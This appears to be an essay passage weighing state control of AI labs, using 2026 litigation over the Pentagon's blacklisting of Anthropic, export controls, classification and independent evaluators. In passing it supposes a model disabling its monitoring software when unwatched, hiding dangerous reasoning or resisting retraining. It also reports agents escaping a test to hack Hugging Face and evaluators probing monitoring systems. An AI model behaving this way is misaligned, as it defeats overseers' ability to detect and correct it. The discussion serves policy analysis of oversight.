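The older law, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military and intelligence systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would do, and notify Congress. The law does not allow a ban across other agencies or an order to contractors to end all dealings with the supplier. On 27 August Lin struck down this designation. She ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had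 punished it without first giving it a hearing. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, allows a similar exclusion. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review its use. The law's definition covers the risk that any person, not just an adversary, might manipulate a product to deny its function. On 25 September the court upheld Hegseth's designation under this law by two votes to one.

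Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that motive was irrelevant. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade association that had backed Anthropic, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean any skilful control and "deny" to mean refusing to grant something. On this reading, a company can be a supply-chain risk because it openly insists on limits. Anthropic had pointed out that it could not alter or switch off a model already running on the department's systems. The court answered that the department would need new versions, which Anthropic shapes through training. It also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

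Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at people who subvert a product by deception, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings can both stand because the statutes differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older one. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Contractors can still use Claude for everything else. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and by late November the court had not decided, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.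 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Defense Production Act lets the president compel a company to accept defence orders and fill them first, whereas a supply-chain designation pushes a company out of military work. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Act, so no court had to decide whether such an order can also cancel a seller's terms of use. If it can, the government could control how the military uses a lab's models without owning any of the lab.

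The Commerce Department used a fourth power, export controls, on 12 June, when it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented and notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which creates a licence requirement for a single company without a general rule. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone in response. The law is unsettled on whether a model that answers a question from abroad has exported anything, an issue raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

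Later that month Commerce let an approved list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after they began. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government owned no part of Anthropic when it took the company's best products off the world market with one letter.

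### Objections to the coercion

Ball conceded that a military might reasonably want permission for all lawful uses, but he objected to punishing companies that refused. In his summary, the government was telling companies to do business on its terms or it would set out to destroy them, which he called a kind of usurpation of private property. He also thought this would hurt American companies abroad. Foreign customers distrust Chinese technology firms because Beijing treats them as military assets, and he feared that they would come to distrust American firms for the same reason.

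The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, written before the designation. The department had agreed to the limits when it signed the contract, and it could cancel and buy from someone else. Alexander also thought destroying Anthropic would make everyone less safe, because he considers it the most safety-conscious lab and expects it to do much of the alignment research that happens before AI surpasses people. He would have preferred the Defense Production Act to the designation, because using the Act would have forced officials to coerce unwilling scientists openly and accept the bad publicity.

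Ball and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel joined a brief in support of Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, and retired military officers also filed supporting briefs. They were defending a private company's freedom to set its own terms, which someone who favours a public laboratory could also do. But the dispute showed how some officials behave when a developer asks for limits, and those officials might one day run a state project.

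### Who would give the orders

A security agency runs the classified project, test case (d), so the first premise is true of it by definition. The civilian national laboratory, test case (c), is harder to judge. Supporters can point out that civilian ownership of a dangerous technology is possible, and that Congress could put a public AI laboratory under a department with no military role.

Civilian control has not always kept a technology out of military hands. Schneier and Sanders want their public agency to resemble the national laboratories, but three of those, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, took over the weapons programme after the Second World War and built bombs for the armed forces. Under civilian ownership, civilians would appoint a laboratory's managers, but the military could still be its most important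 customer.

The events of 2026 also show how quickly civilian agencies follow a president. According to Lin's order, the federal personnel office, the housing finance regulator and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had all blocked or refused the use of Claude within days of Trump's post. None of them was involved in the dispute over weapons. A civilian laboratory whose director the president could dismiss at will would probably obey a similar instruction. Protection from dismissal, which Senator Sanders's bill gives its commissioners, would make it easier for the director to refuse.

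The security agencies did not all act the same way, however. In April, a month after the designation, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that still disagreed about the company in September. Howard Lutnick is the Commerce Secretary who had signed the export order and then withdrawn it. A civilian laboratory could find allies in such a government, but its independence would depend on who was winning the internal argument at the time.

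### Whether they would put advantage first

The way Hegseth's department treated limits on AI use strongly supports the second premise. In January he issued an AI strategy that dismissed "utopian idealism" about responsible AI and required the "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The department then insisted on the right to use Claude in autonomous weapons, although its developers had warned that it was not ready.

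Katsas's opinion shows the reasoning behind this. He took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Extra safeguards reduce the risk that a system acts when it should have stopped, which worries safety advocates most, but can increase the risk that it does nothing when soldiers need it, which worries commanders in battle most. Commanders and advocates will therefore set safeguards at different levels even if both are competent and sincere.

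The department had accepted the same two limits in 2024 and again in 2025, though, and Ball dates its change in attitude to Michael's arrival and his review of the contracts. Armed forces also have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. The department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a top-secret clearance, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it. Officials who demand the legal right to use AI in some way also may not plan to use it that way.

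Commerce's export order held back models that Anthropic had already released, but this does not necessarily show that the state is more careful than a company. Commerce was concerned with "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong people, and its restrictions applied to foreigners, so an official who cared only about keeping an advantage over China could have written the same order.

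All this evidence concerns the use of finished models. Nobody in the dispute had to decide whether to halt a training run because a model had begun to deceive its developers. A general would have an obvious reason to halt such a run, since a weapon with its own aims is worse than no weapon. The pressure to continue would come from uncertainty. If researchers thought there was a 20% chance that a model was misaligned, and intelligence officers thought China was three months behind, a security agency might well let the training run go on. The second premise is therefore well supported for limits on weapons and surveillance in case (d), but only plausible for misalignment. In case (c), it holds if the president makes winning a race the laboratory's goal.

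### What the power to refuse is worth

Nationalization would end the company's power to refuse, because officials could replace any manager who refused. Employees could still resign. Alexander says Claude currently resists retraining for harmful purposes, though he guesses that Anthropic could overcome this with a lot of work. A state owner could presumably do the same.

How much would be lost under state control depends on how well a private lab can limit military use now. Anthropic's limits existed only in a contract. Lin found that the company could not enforce them technically or see the department's prompts, so officials could have broken them without Anthropic finding out. Alexander doubts that the company could easily have sued over classified work even if it had known. Anthropic has more power over its next model than over those it has delivered, because it can refuse to sell the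 new one or train it to decline certain tasks.

One company's refusal also has little effect if others will sell. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Ball says OpenAI's deal lacks the same contractual protections and depends on technical safeguards, such as a system that could detect and block requests for mass surveillance. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Anthropic's refusal mattered so much because, by Ball's account, Claude was then the only language model available on classified systems.

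Anthropic claims that the designation that followed its refusal has also cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters. In its request for a rehearing, the company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling survives, private labs will still be able to refuse, but the government will be able to make refusal very costly. Opponents of consolidation would then be defending a weaker safeguard than the one they had in 2025.

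### The war in Iran

Private labs already work for the armed forces, so a state project may differ only in how much military work it does. The 2026 American war in Iran challenges the view that private ownership restrains military use.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military has confirmed using AI tools in that war and says humans make the final decisions. Anthropic's two limits would have allowed this. They ruled out weapons that choose and kill with no human involved, but not a system that recommends hundreds of targets for people to approve, however little time those people have for each one. Ball mentions recommending targets to human reviewers as a possible use under the contract for classified work.

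Amodei also said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation. So the company reserved its refusals for two uses it considered especially dangerous and left all others to a department whose prompts it could not see.

The war also weakened the company's position in court. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of the department's choice of AI suppliers during "an active military conflict".

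Private ownership still made a difference. If the department had owned Claude, it would not have had to ask anyone about using it in autonomous weapons, and the public would probably not have heard of the disagreement. Because Anthropic was a separate company, officials had to state their demand, defend it before judges and look for another supplier. When a lab is private, both the company and the state must agree to a use of its AI, at least until the state finds a more willing company.

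The third premise holds completely in case (d). In case (c), state ownership would also remove the company's power, but Congress could replace it with something stronger, such as a ban on domestic mass surveillance in the lab's founding law. A secretary of war could not renegotiate a statute the way Hegseth tried to renegotiate a contract. Someone would still have to enforce the law, but a safety advocate might reasonably prefer a civilian lab with binding limits on use to a private lab whose limits last only until the next contract.

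### Who should set limits on force

Many Americans would regard the loss of a company's veto as an improvement. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, argues that officials accountable to the public, not profit-seeking companies, should define the terms of war. He says a company may decline the government's business, but it can't embed itself in military systems and then reserve a veto over lawful operations. The institute filed the only brief on the government's side at the D.C. Circuit.

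This objection is serious whatever one thinks of Hegseth, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Someone who admires Anthropic's two limits might object if a different chief executive refused to let the military use its models to defend an ally, or demanded a say in foreign policy in exchange for a better model. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic also supports Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government would not leave such an important technology to private companies.

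However, Anthropic claimed less than a veto. Amodei publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only the right not to sell Claude for two purposes, and a customer with other suppliers can buy from them instead. A refusal to sell comes closest to a veto when one lab is far ahead of the rest or is the only one connected to classified systems, as Anthropic briefly was.

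People who appeal to elected government also assume that elected representatives have made the decision, but Congress has not passed a law on whether agencies may use AI to analyse bought data on millions of Americans. Ball points out that under an "all lawful uses" clause, the administration decides what is lawful until a court stops it. In this case, the power would have gone to appointees interpreting old statutes, often in secret.

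Safety advocates who oppose consolidation should accept Thayer's argument as a good reason not to rely permanently on the consciences of chief executives. But it doesn't require the state to own the labs. Congress could limit the Department of War's use of autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, whichever company supplied the model. A company that disliked those limits could argue for changing them like anyone else.

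## Classification and the loss of outside scrutiny

Congress can limit what the military does with AI only if it knows what the models can do and how they fail. Scientists outside a lab need the same information to check its safety claims. Opponents of consolidation argue that a state project would keep this information from Congress and outside scientists because the law would make much of its work secret. They argue that its managers would then make dangerous mistakes that outsiders could have caught. This is a reason to oppose consolidation only if private labs are more open than a state project would be, and so far they have been only partly open.

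### Who may make information secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets out the main American rules for classifying information. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they authorise can classify information if they judge that its release could damage national security. The level depends on the harm they expect: confidential for damage, secret for serious damage and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. Anyone who reuses the information in a new document must copy its marking, so one decision about a model could make thousands of later reports classified.

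To read classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular information. Two scientists with top-secret clearances may work on the same corridor and have no right to compare results.

The order covers only information that the government produces, owns or controls, or that others produce for it. Officials therefore can't use it to classify what OpenAI's researchers discover at the company's own expense, but they could if the same researchers made the discovery on a government project or contract. Consolidation would let officials classify a large body of research that they can't classify now.

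The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. But the officials who made a mistake may also decide whether releasing a report about it would endanger security. If they classify the report, people without clearances can't read it to challenge that decision.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, information about how to design atomic weapons or produce their fuel is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. People call this information "born secret" because nobody has to decide to classify it. No such rule covers AI. If Congress passed one, a university researcher might need permission to publish a new training method, or a test showing that a common method produces deceptive models.

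The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Its first exemption covers properly classified material, and its third covers material that another law protects, such as nuclear data. Sometimes an agency can refuse to confirm that a record exists. The Act doesn't apply to private companies, so it gives the public no right to Anthropic's test results today. A civilian national laboratory, test case (c), could be more open than any company if Congress made it a federal agency and kept most of its work unclassified. But contractors run most of the existing national laboratories, and the Act doesn't reach all of their records.

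### The path of one safety finding

Suppose testers discover that an unreleased model disables its monitoring software in 2% of trials, but only when it has evidence that nobody is watching. What happens next depends on where the testers work.

| | Private lab with outside evaluators | Classified project |
|---|---|---|
| **Who reads the finding** | Safety staff, executives and the evaluators, then the public if the company reports it | Senior officials, and cleared staff who need to know |
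| **Who can rerun the test** | Other staff and the evaluators, then customers and academics after release | A second cleared team, if the director gives it access |
| **Who can object** | Staff, the evaluators and anyone who reads a published report | Staff through official channels, and any members of Congress who receive briefings |

Outside testers have found faults that companies missed. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, describes two such cases in its *Updates*. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also had three weeks. A government inspector with a clearance might have found the same weaknesses,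 so these cases support outside testing more than private ownership.

A published report also lets outsiders dispute a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey whose small sample and broad questions gave little evidence about the overall risk. A reviewer inside a classified project could write the same criticism, but only people with access would learn of the disagreement.

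News of an accident also spreads more widely outside classified programs. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked a minister whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), relies on press reports of the incident. If the same agents had escaped from a classified test and attacked another classified system, she probably wouldn't have heard about it.

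Most of the openness of private labs is voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests many leading models before release, and a minister confirmed in December that it still does (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Three months earlier, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute.

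### A few dozen people judging the system

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, argued against secret development in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He predicted that the people running an AGI project would fear a public backlash, faster competition and orders to stop, so they would hide what their systems could do while using them to build stronger ones. He guessed that companies already waited three to nine months between creating a new ability and announcing it.

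He expects the leaders to tell the White House, partly for protection, since a president who already supports the project will see whistleblowers as traitors. Only a few dozen people will then be checking whether the newest systems are aligned. An equally small group of executives and officials will read their reports and decide which warnings to act on.

People inside the project will have strong motives to believe that they haven't taken huge risks. Suppose researchers propose to retrain a model so that they can monitor its reasoning. The work would take months, produce a weaker model, and might not succeed. Managers can tell themselves that the model's reasoning is probably harmless, but the model may be hiding dangerous reasoning. Outside experts could question the managers' judgement, but each new expert might leak secrets, so the project will admit very few. Kokotajlo thinks the most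 likely result is a misaligned AI, far more capable than people, whose makers think it is safe.

Kokotajlo's example from the Manhattan Project partly counts against his argument. Some physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. A small, secret group did the calculations and correctly concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo replies that an AI project would face similar disputes with fewer calculations and more speculation. Physicists could use known laws to estimate how a fireball would behave, but nobody has comparable laws for predicting which goals a model will acquire in training. A second opinion is worth more when the theory is poor, because the first group can't easily check its own work.

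Kokotajlo describes a company working with a few officials, so his argument applies to a secretive company as well as to a state project. Classification would make the secrecy worse. Researchers who disclosed secrets would risk prison, whereas a company can usually only dismiss or sue them, and managers would have a lawful reason to keep critics out. A government could also impose these restrictions without a merger, by classifying the work it buys from one lab.

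Kokotajlo used to think that openness was dangerous. He expected news of progress to set off a race won by someone who cut corners or used AI to seize power, and he hoped that responsible people would get to AGI first. He changed his mind because he now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse the power AGI would give them. He also expects the Chinese government to learn what is going on anyway, much as Soviet spies kept Stalin better informed about the Manhattan Project than Congress was.

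Kokotajlo now proposes a compromise in which developers keep the model weights secret but publish much of the rest. They would post their best internal scores on measures of ability and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use inside the company, to attack it and study its alignment. They would also publish and update a safety case, a document explaining why they believe the system isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without approval. He thinks this could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into examining the safety cases and the models, though he isn't confident in the details.

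The claim that rivals learn the secrets anyway is a better argument for this compromise when the rival is China than when it is a criminal group or a small state. Those groups have no network of spies inside a frontier lab, so they might learn things from publication that they couldn't otherwise find out. Keeping the weights secret prevents them from running the model, but a detailed report could still show them which dangerous tasks AI has made easier. And 10,000 researchers with access to a model could record its answers and use them to train a copy, although monitoring would catch some who tried.

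### How secret programmes settle disputes

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made a more general case against secrecy in a 1989 essay published by the Foresight Institute. When engineers in an open field disagree, either side can appeal to outside experts. In a secret programme they mostly can't, so whoever has more influence over the managers tends to win. Managers choose the option that protects an earlier decision or pleases their superiors. This may do little harm when a programme is making small improvements to a known design, but it does more when the programme attempts something new, because such work usually needs several changes of direction, and each change embarrasses someone.

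Kantrowitz also thought the damage would grow over time. A normally open society can do well with a sudden secret effort in wartime, because its scientists bring their habits of criticism with them. On this view, the Manhattan Project succeeded because it was short enough that those habits survived. If the secrecy continues, people learn that nobody outside will see waste or failure, and standards fall.

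His essay supports these claims with few examples or sources. The claim about lasting decay is weaker. The National Security Agency, which has worked in secret since 1952, knew of an important code-breaking method called differential cryptanalysis years before academics published it. Companies routinely develop products in secret without obviously decaying, although customers eventually test the results. It is hard to tell whether an agency that remained good would have been better if it had worked openly.

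The claim about disputes is more plausible and matters more here. A state project that expected to build AGI within a few years could finish before its standards had time to decline, but it would have to settle disputes about alignment from its first month.

Secret evidence can also mislead insiders about how much they need to hurry. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, spent years on classified studies that assumed such a force. In 1961, a new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, about a tenth of the American number. Outsiders could not effectively dispute the original forecasts without access to the evidence. However, secret satellite photography corrected those forecasts, so classification also protected the means of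 finding the error.

### The radiation experiments

The history of American radiation research shows how a security rule can become a way to avoid blame. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to know how quickly the body excreted it, so they could estimate from urine samples how much a weapons worker had absorbed. Almost none of the patients knew what the injections contained.

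The research had a safety purpose, and secrecy about plutonium had a military justification during the war. That justification weakened after the war, but officials found other reasons to keep the work hidden. On 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Commission sent a memo telling its office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to withhold and classify as secret any document about experiments on humans that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

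Officials applied similar reasoning to hazards at the plants. Later in 1947, staff at Oak Ridge complained about papers that broke no security rule but worried the Commission's insurance branch. These papers dealt with contaminated soil and water around the Commission's sites, possible genetic effects of radiation and dangers to employees. The staff observed that releasing them led to insurance claims, trouble with workers and bad publicity. Workers and neighbours needed this information to protect themselves, and the officials objected to what those people might do with it.

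Haywood's memo remained hidden until the 1990s. In 1994, after a newspaper identified some of the plutonium patients, President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. It reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers and probably harmed nobody. But the committee found that officials had kept some experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and legal liability, and because they feared the public would misunderstand and turn against their programmes. It recommended that the government apologise to and compensate the people it had hidden information from for these reasons, or their families.

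Managers of a classified AI project would face similar temptations. If a model deceived its testers, the managers could truthfully say that a report would reveal a weakness to an enemy, but they might also lose their budget if the report came out. Outsiders couldn't tell which motive had led the managers to keep it secret, and the managers might not know themselves.

The case is less useful for comparing governments with companies. Tobacco and asbestos companies hid evidence of deadly harm for decades without any power to classify it. Presidents have also since issued classification rules that ban using secrecy to hide embarrassment. The radiation experiments show that even a civilian agency such as the Commission may hide safety information when the law lets it, which is also relevant to case (c).

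### What the labs keep secret

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked inside Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

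METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The estimate that METR could publish in most detail came from an index that combines scores on many tests. On this index, the rate of progress had risen by a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A reader with only these numbers might reasonably doubt that the rate had doubled.

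METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed from the report most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this confidential information could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown whether the acceleration would continue. He thinks Congress should subpoena the full report.

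The outsiders also compared what Anthropic had written privately with what it had published. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

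The number mattered because Anthropic had made a doubling an early warning sign in its safety framework. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has been no more willing to share the missing evidence with lawmakers. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full report. White (2026) refused for Anthropic on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) asked the same day, in a letter of the same title, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity was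 a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent the company from showing it to a committee in private.

Anthropic therefore did much of what opponents fear from a state project. It let a small group see the evidence, published a conclusion and withheld from the public most of what others would need to check it. The main difference is that the public knows this happened. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's own findings depended on them, so Byrne knew what to ask for. In a classified project, an inspector could be prosecuted for revealing that a secret report existed.

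### Terms for the evaluators

In October Anthropic turned this kind of access into a standing arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information. The company justifies this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on the grounds that such information could help malicious actors and that facts about its computing power and training are commercially valuable.

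In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if a lab were about to release a model or begin a large training run.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to lab employees, and that some lab employees have desks in the building where it works. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

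METR's record partly answers the charge about independence. It has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public, and it doesn't need the labs' money because it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because six people working at desks Anthropic provides can tell the public that something is wrong but can't demand a document or stop a training run.

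Under regulated competition, public inspectors with legal powers would fix this problem, especially if a company needed their agreement before cutting anything from a safety report. Such inspectors are also the answer to Karpf's similar criticism. A private race with voluntary evaluators has a smaller advantage over a classified project, and could lose it the next time a company and its evaluators disagree.

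### What secrecy protects

Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. A report on how well a model helps people make a pathogen may contain the steps that worked. A list of flaws AI has found in banking software is useful to thieves until the banks fix them. Details of a lab's defences can help someone steal its model weights. Supporters of a state project can argue that companies don't keep such secrets well enough, and that classification exists for this kind of information.

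Secrecy has also slowed a dangerous rival. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group in New York found that very pure graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and agreed not to publish. German physicists tested less pure graphite, concluded it wouldn't work and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. The Americans kept quiet voluntarily, more than a year before the Manhattan Project began. They withheld one technical result that would have helped a competitor, but the existence of uranium research was widely known.

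Giving outsiders access also adds risks. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models, and later probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near misses. An evaluator with private information about several labs is an attractive target, and a small nonprofit can't defend itself as well as an intelligence agency can.

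These dangers support Kokotajlo's distinction between publishing a model's behaviour and publishing the means to copy or misuse it. The hypothetical finding about the monitoring software could appear with the failure rate and how the testers measured it, but without the model's weights or training methods. METR's experience shows that the distinction can be hard to apply, since facts about how fast Anthropic was improving also gave clues about its methods. The strongest evidence about some risks will probably always be sensitive, so someone other than the developer has to read it in private.

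### Inspectors with clearances

A classified project could allow outside scrutiny by giving the reviewers security clearances. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should merge the labs, but describes ways to make a merged project safer. Technical staff would have to report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. Employees could raise concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and someone would have to resolve each complaint. An audit team and a separate risk team would check the managers. Above them, a board of technical experts would have authority from Congress to block new training runs.

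Urgent warnings would travel through a system modelled on CRITIC, which carries intelligence alerts to the president. In its first year, beginning in 1959, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A faster channel would help if managers were slow to hear about a danger, but not if they had heard and didn't want to believe it. Kokotajlo fears the second case most, so the board's power to refuse is the more important part of the plan.

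An inspection body funded by Congress could be larger than anything the labs have accepted so far. METR's study of Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half people, while Congress could pay for a hundred cleared inspectors with their own computers and the right to rerun any test. They would still be far fewer than the 10,000 researchers in Kokotajlo's proposal, and most would come from the few experts who could get a clearance and were willing to give up publishing. The clearance requirement would exclude many foreign researchers, on whom the field depends.

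The United States has an outside inspectorate for secret nuclear work. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the plants that make and maintain nuclear weapons. Its staff hold clearances and inspect the sites. The board can't give orders, but it publishes recommendations, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject them. A similar board for AI could announce that a project had failed a safety test without describing the model. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted the board's access to some sites and information, and Congress had to pass a law to secure that access. A president who wanted an AI project to move faster might restrict inspectors in the same way, and they could lose months of access while Congress argued.

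Briefings for Congress are easier to arrange but provide weaker oversight. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, which the War Department hid in larger budgets. In 1944 officials told seven congressional leaders what the money was for, and a few more members visited Oak Ridge in 1945. Kokotajlo says officials hid the project from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding. Vice President Harry Truman learned the details only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president.

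Congress now has permanent intelligence committees and rules about what agencies must tell it. But for the most sensitive military programmes, the defence secretary can still limit reports to the senior members of the defence committees. Those members would have little chance of judging whether a model was deceiving its testers unless they could bring in their own cleared scientists. A senator who concluded that the project was unsafe could ask the president to stop it or try to persuade colleagues to cut its funding, but would not be allowed to tell those colleagues why.

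## Lawsuits, whistleblowers and the press

When a private company's AI hurts someone, victims can sue, regulators can investigate, investors can demand to know the risks, and employees can talk to reporters, and none of them needs a security clearance. A state project would escape many of these pressures, because in the United States the government is harder to sue than a company and leaking military secrets is a crime. How much that matters depends on whether these pressures have made private labs safer.

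### How a company answers for harm

A person injured by a company can bring a tort suit, which seeks money for wrongful harm. In a negligence suit, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In a product-liability suit, the victim must show that the product had a defective design or lacked a proper warning, but may not have to prove carelessness. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability claim go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy.

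Tort suits deter people from harming others and compensate the injured, as Contino and Kuersten (2023) explain in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, a legal overview for Congress. Tort suits also bring out facts, because each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath before a trial. Tobacco companies kept their research on smoking secret for decades, until lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release millions of pages.

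Other pressures don't require a victim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate a company for unfair or deceptive conduct. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its main risks, and buyers can sue if it leaves out something important. Reporters can publish what employees tell them. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened to cancel the shares of departing staff who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo had refused. OpenAI dropped the threat within days, and no court was involved.

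### Suing the government

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. For much of American history, a person injured by a federal employee could usually only ask Congress for a special payment. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gave general consent to suits over employees' negligence where a private person would be liable under state law. If a postal driver runs someone over, the victim can sue the United States much as they would sue a delivery company. But a judge decides the case without a jury and can't award punitive damages.

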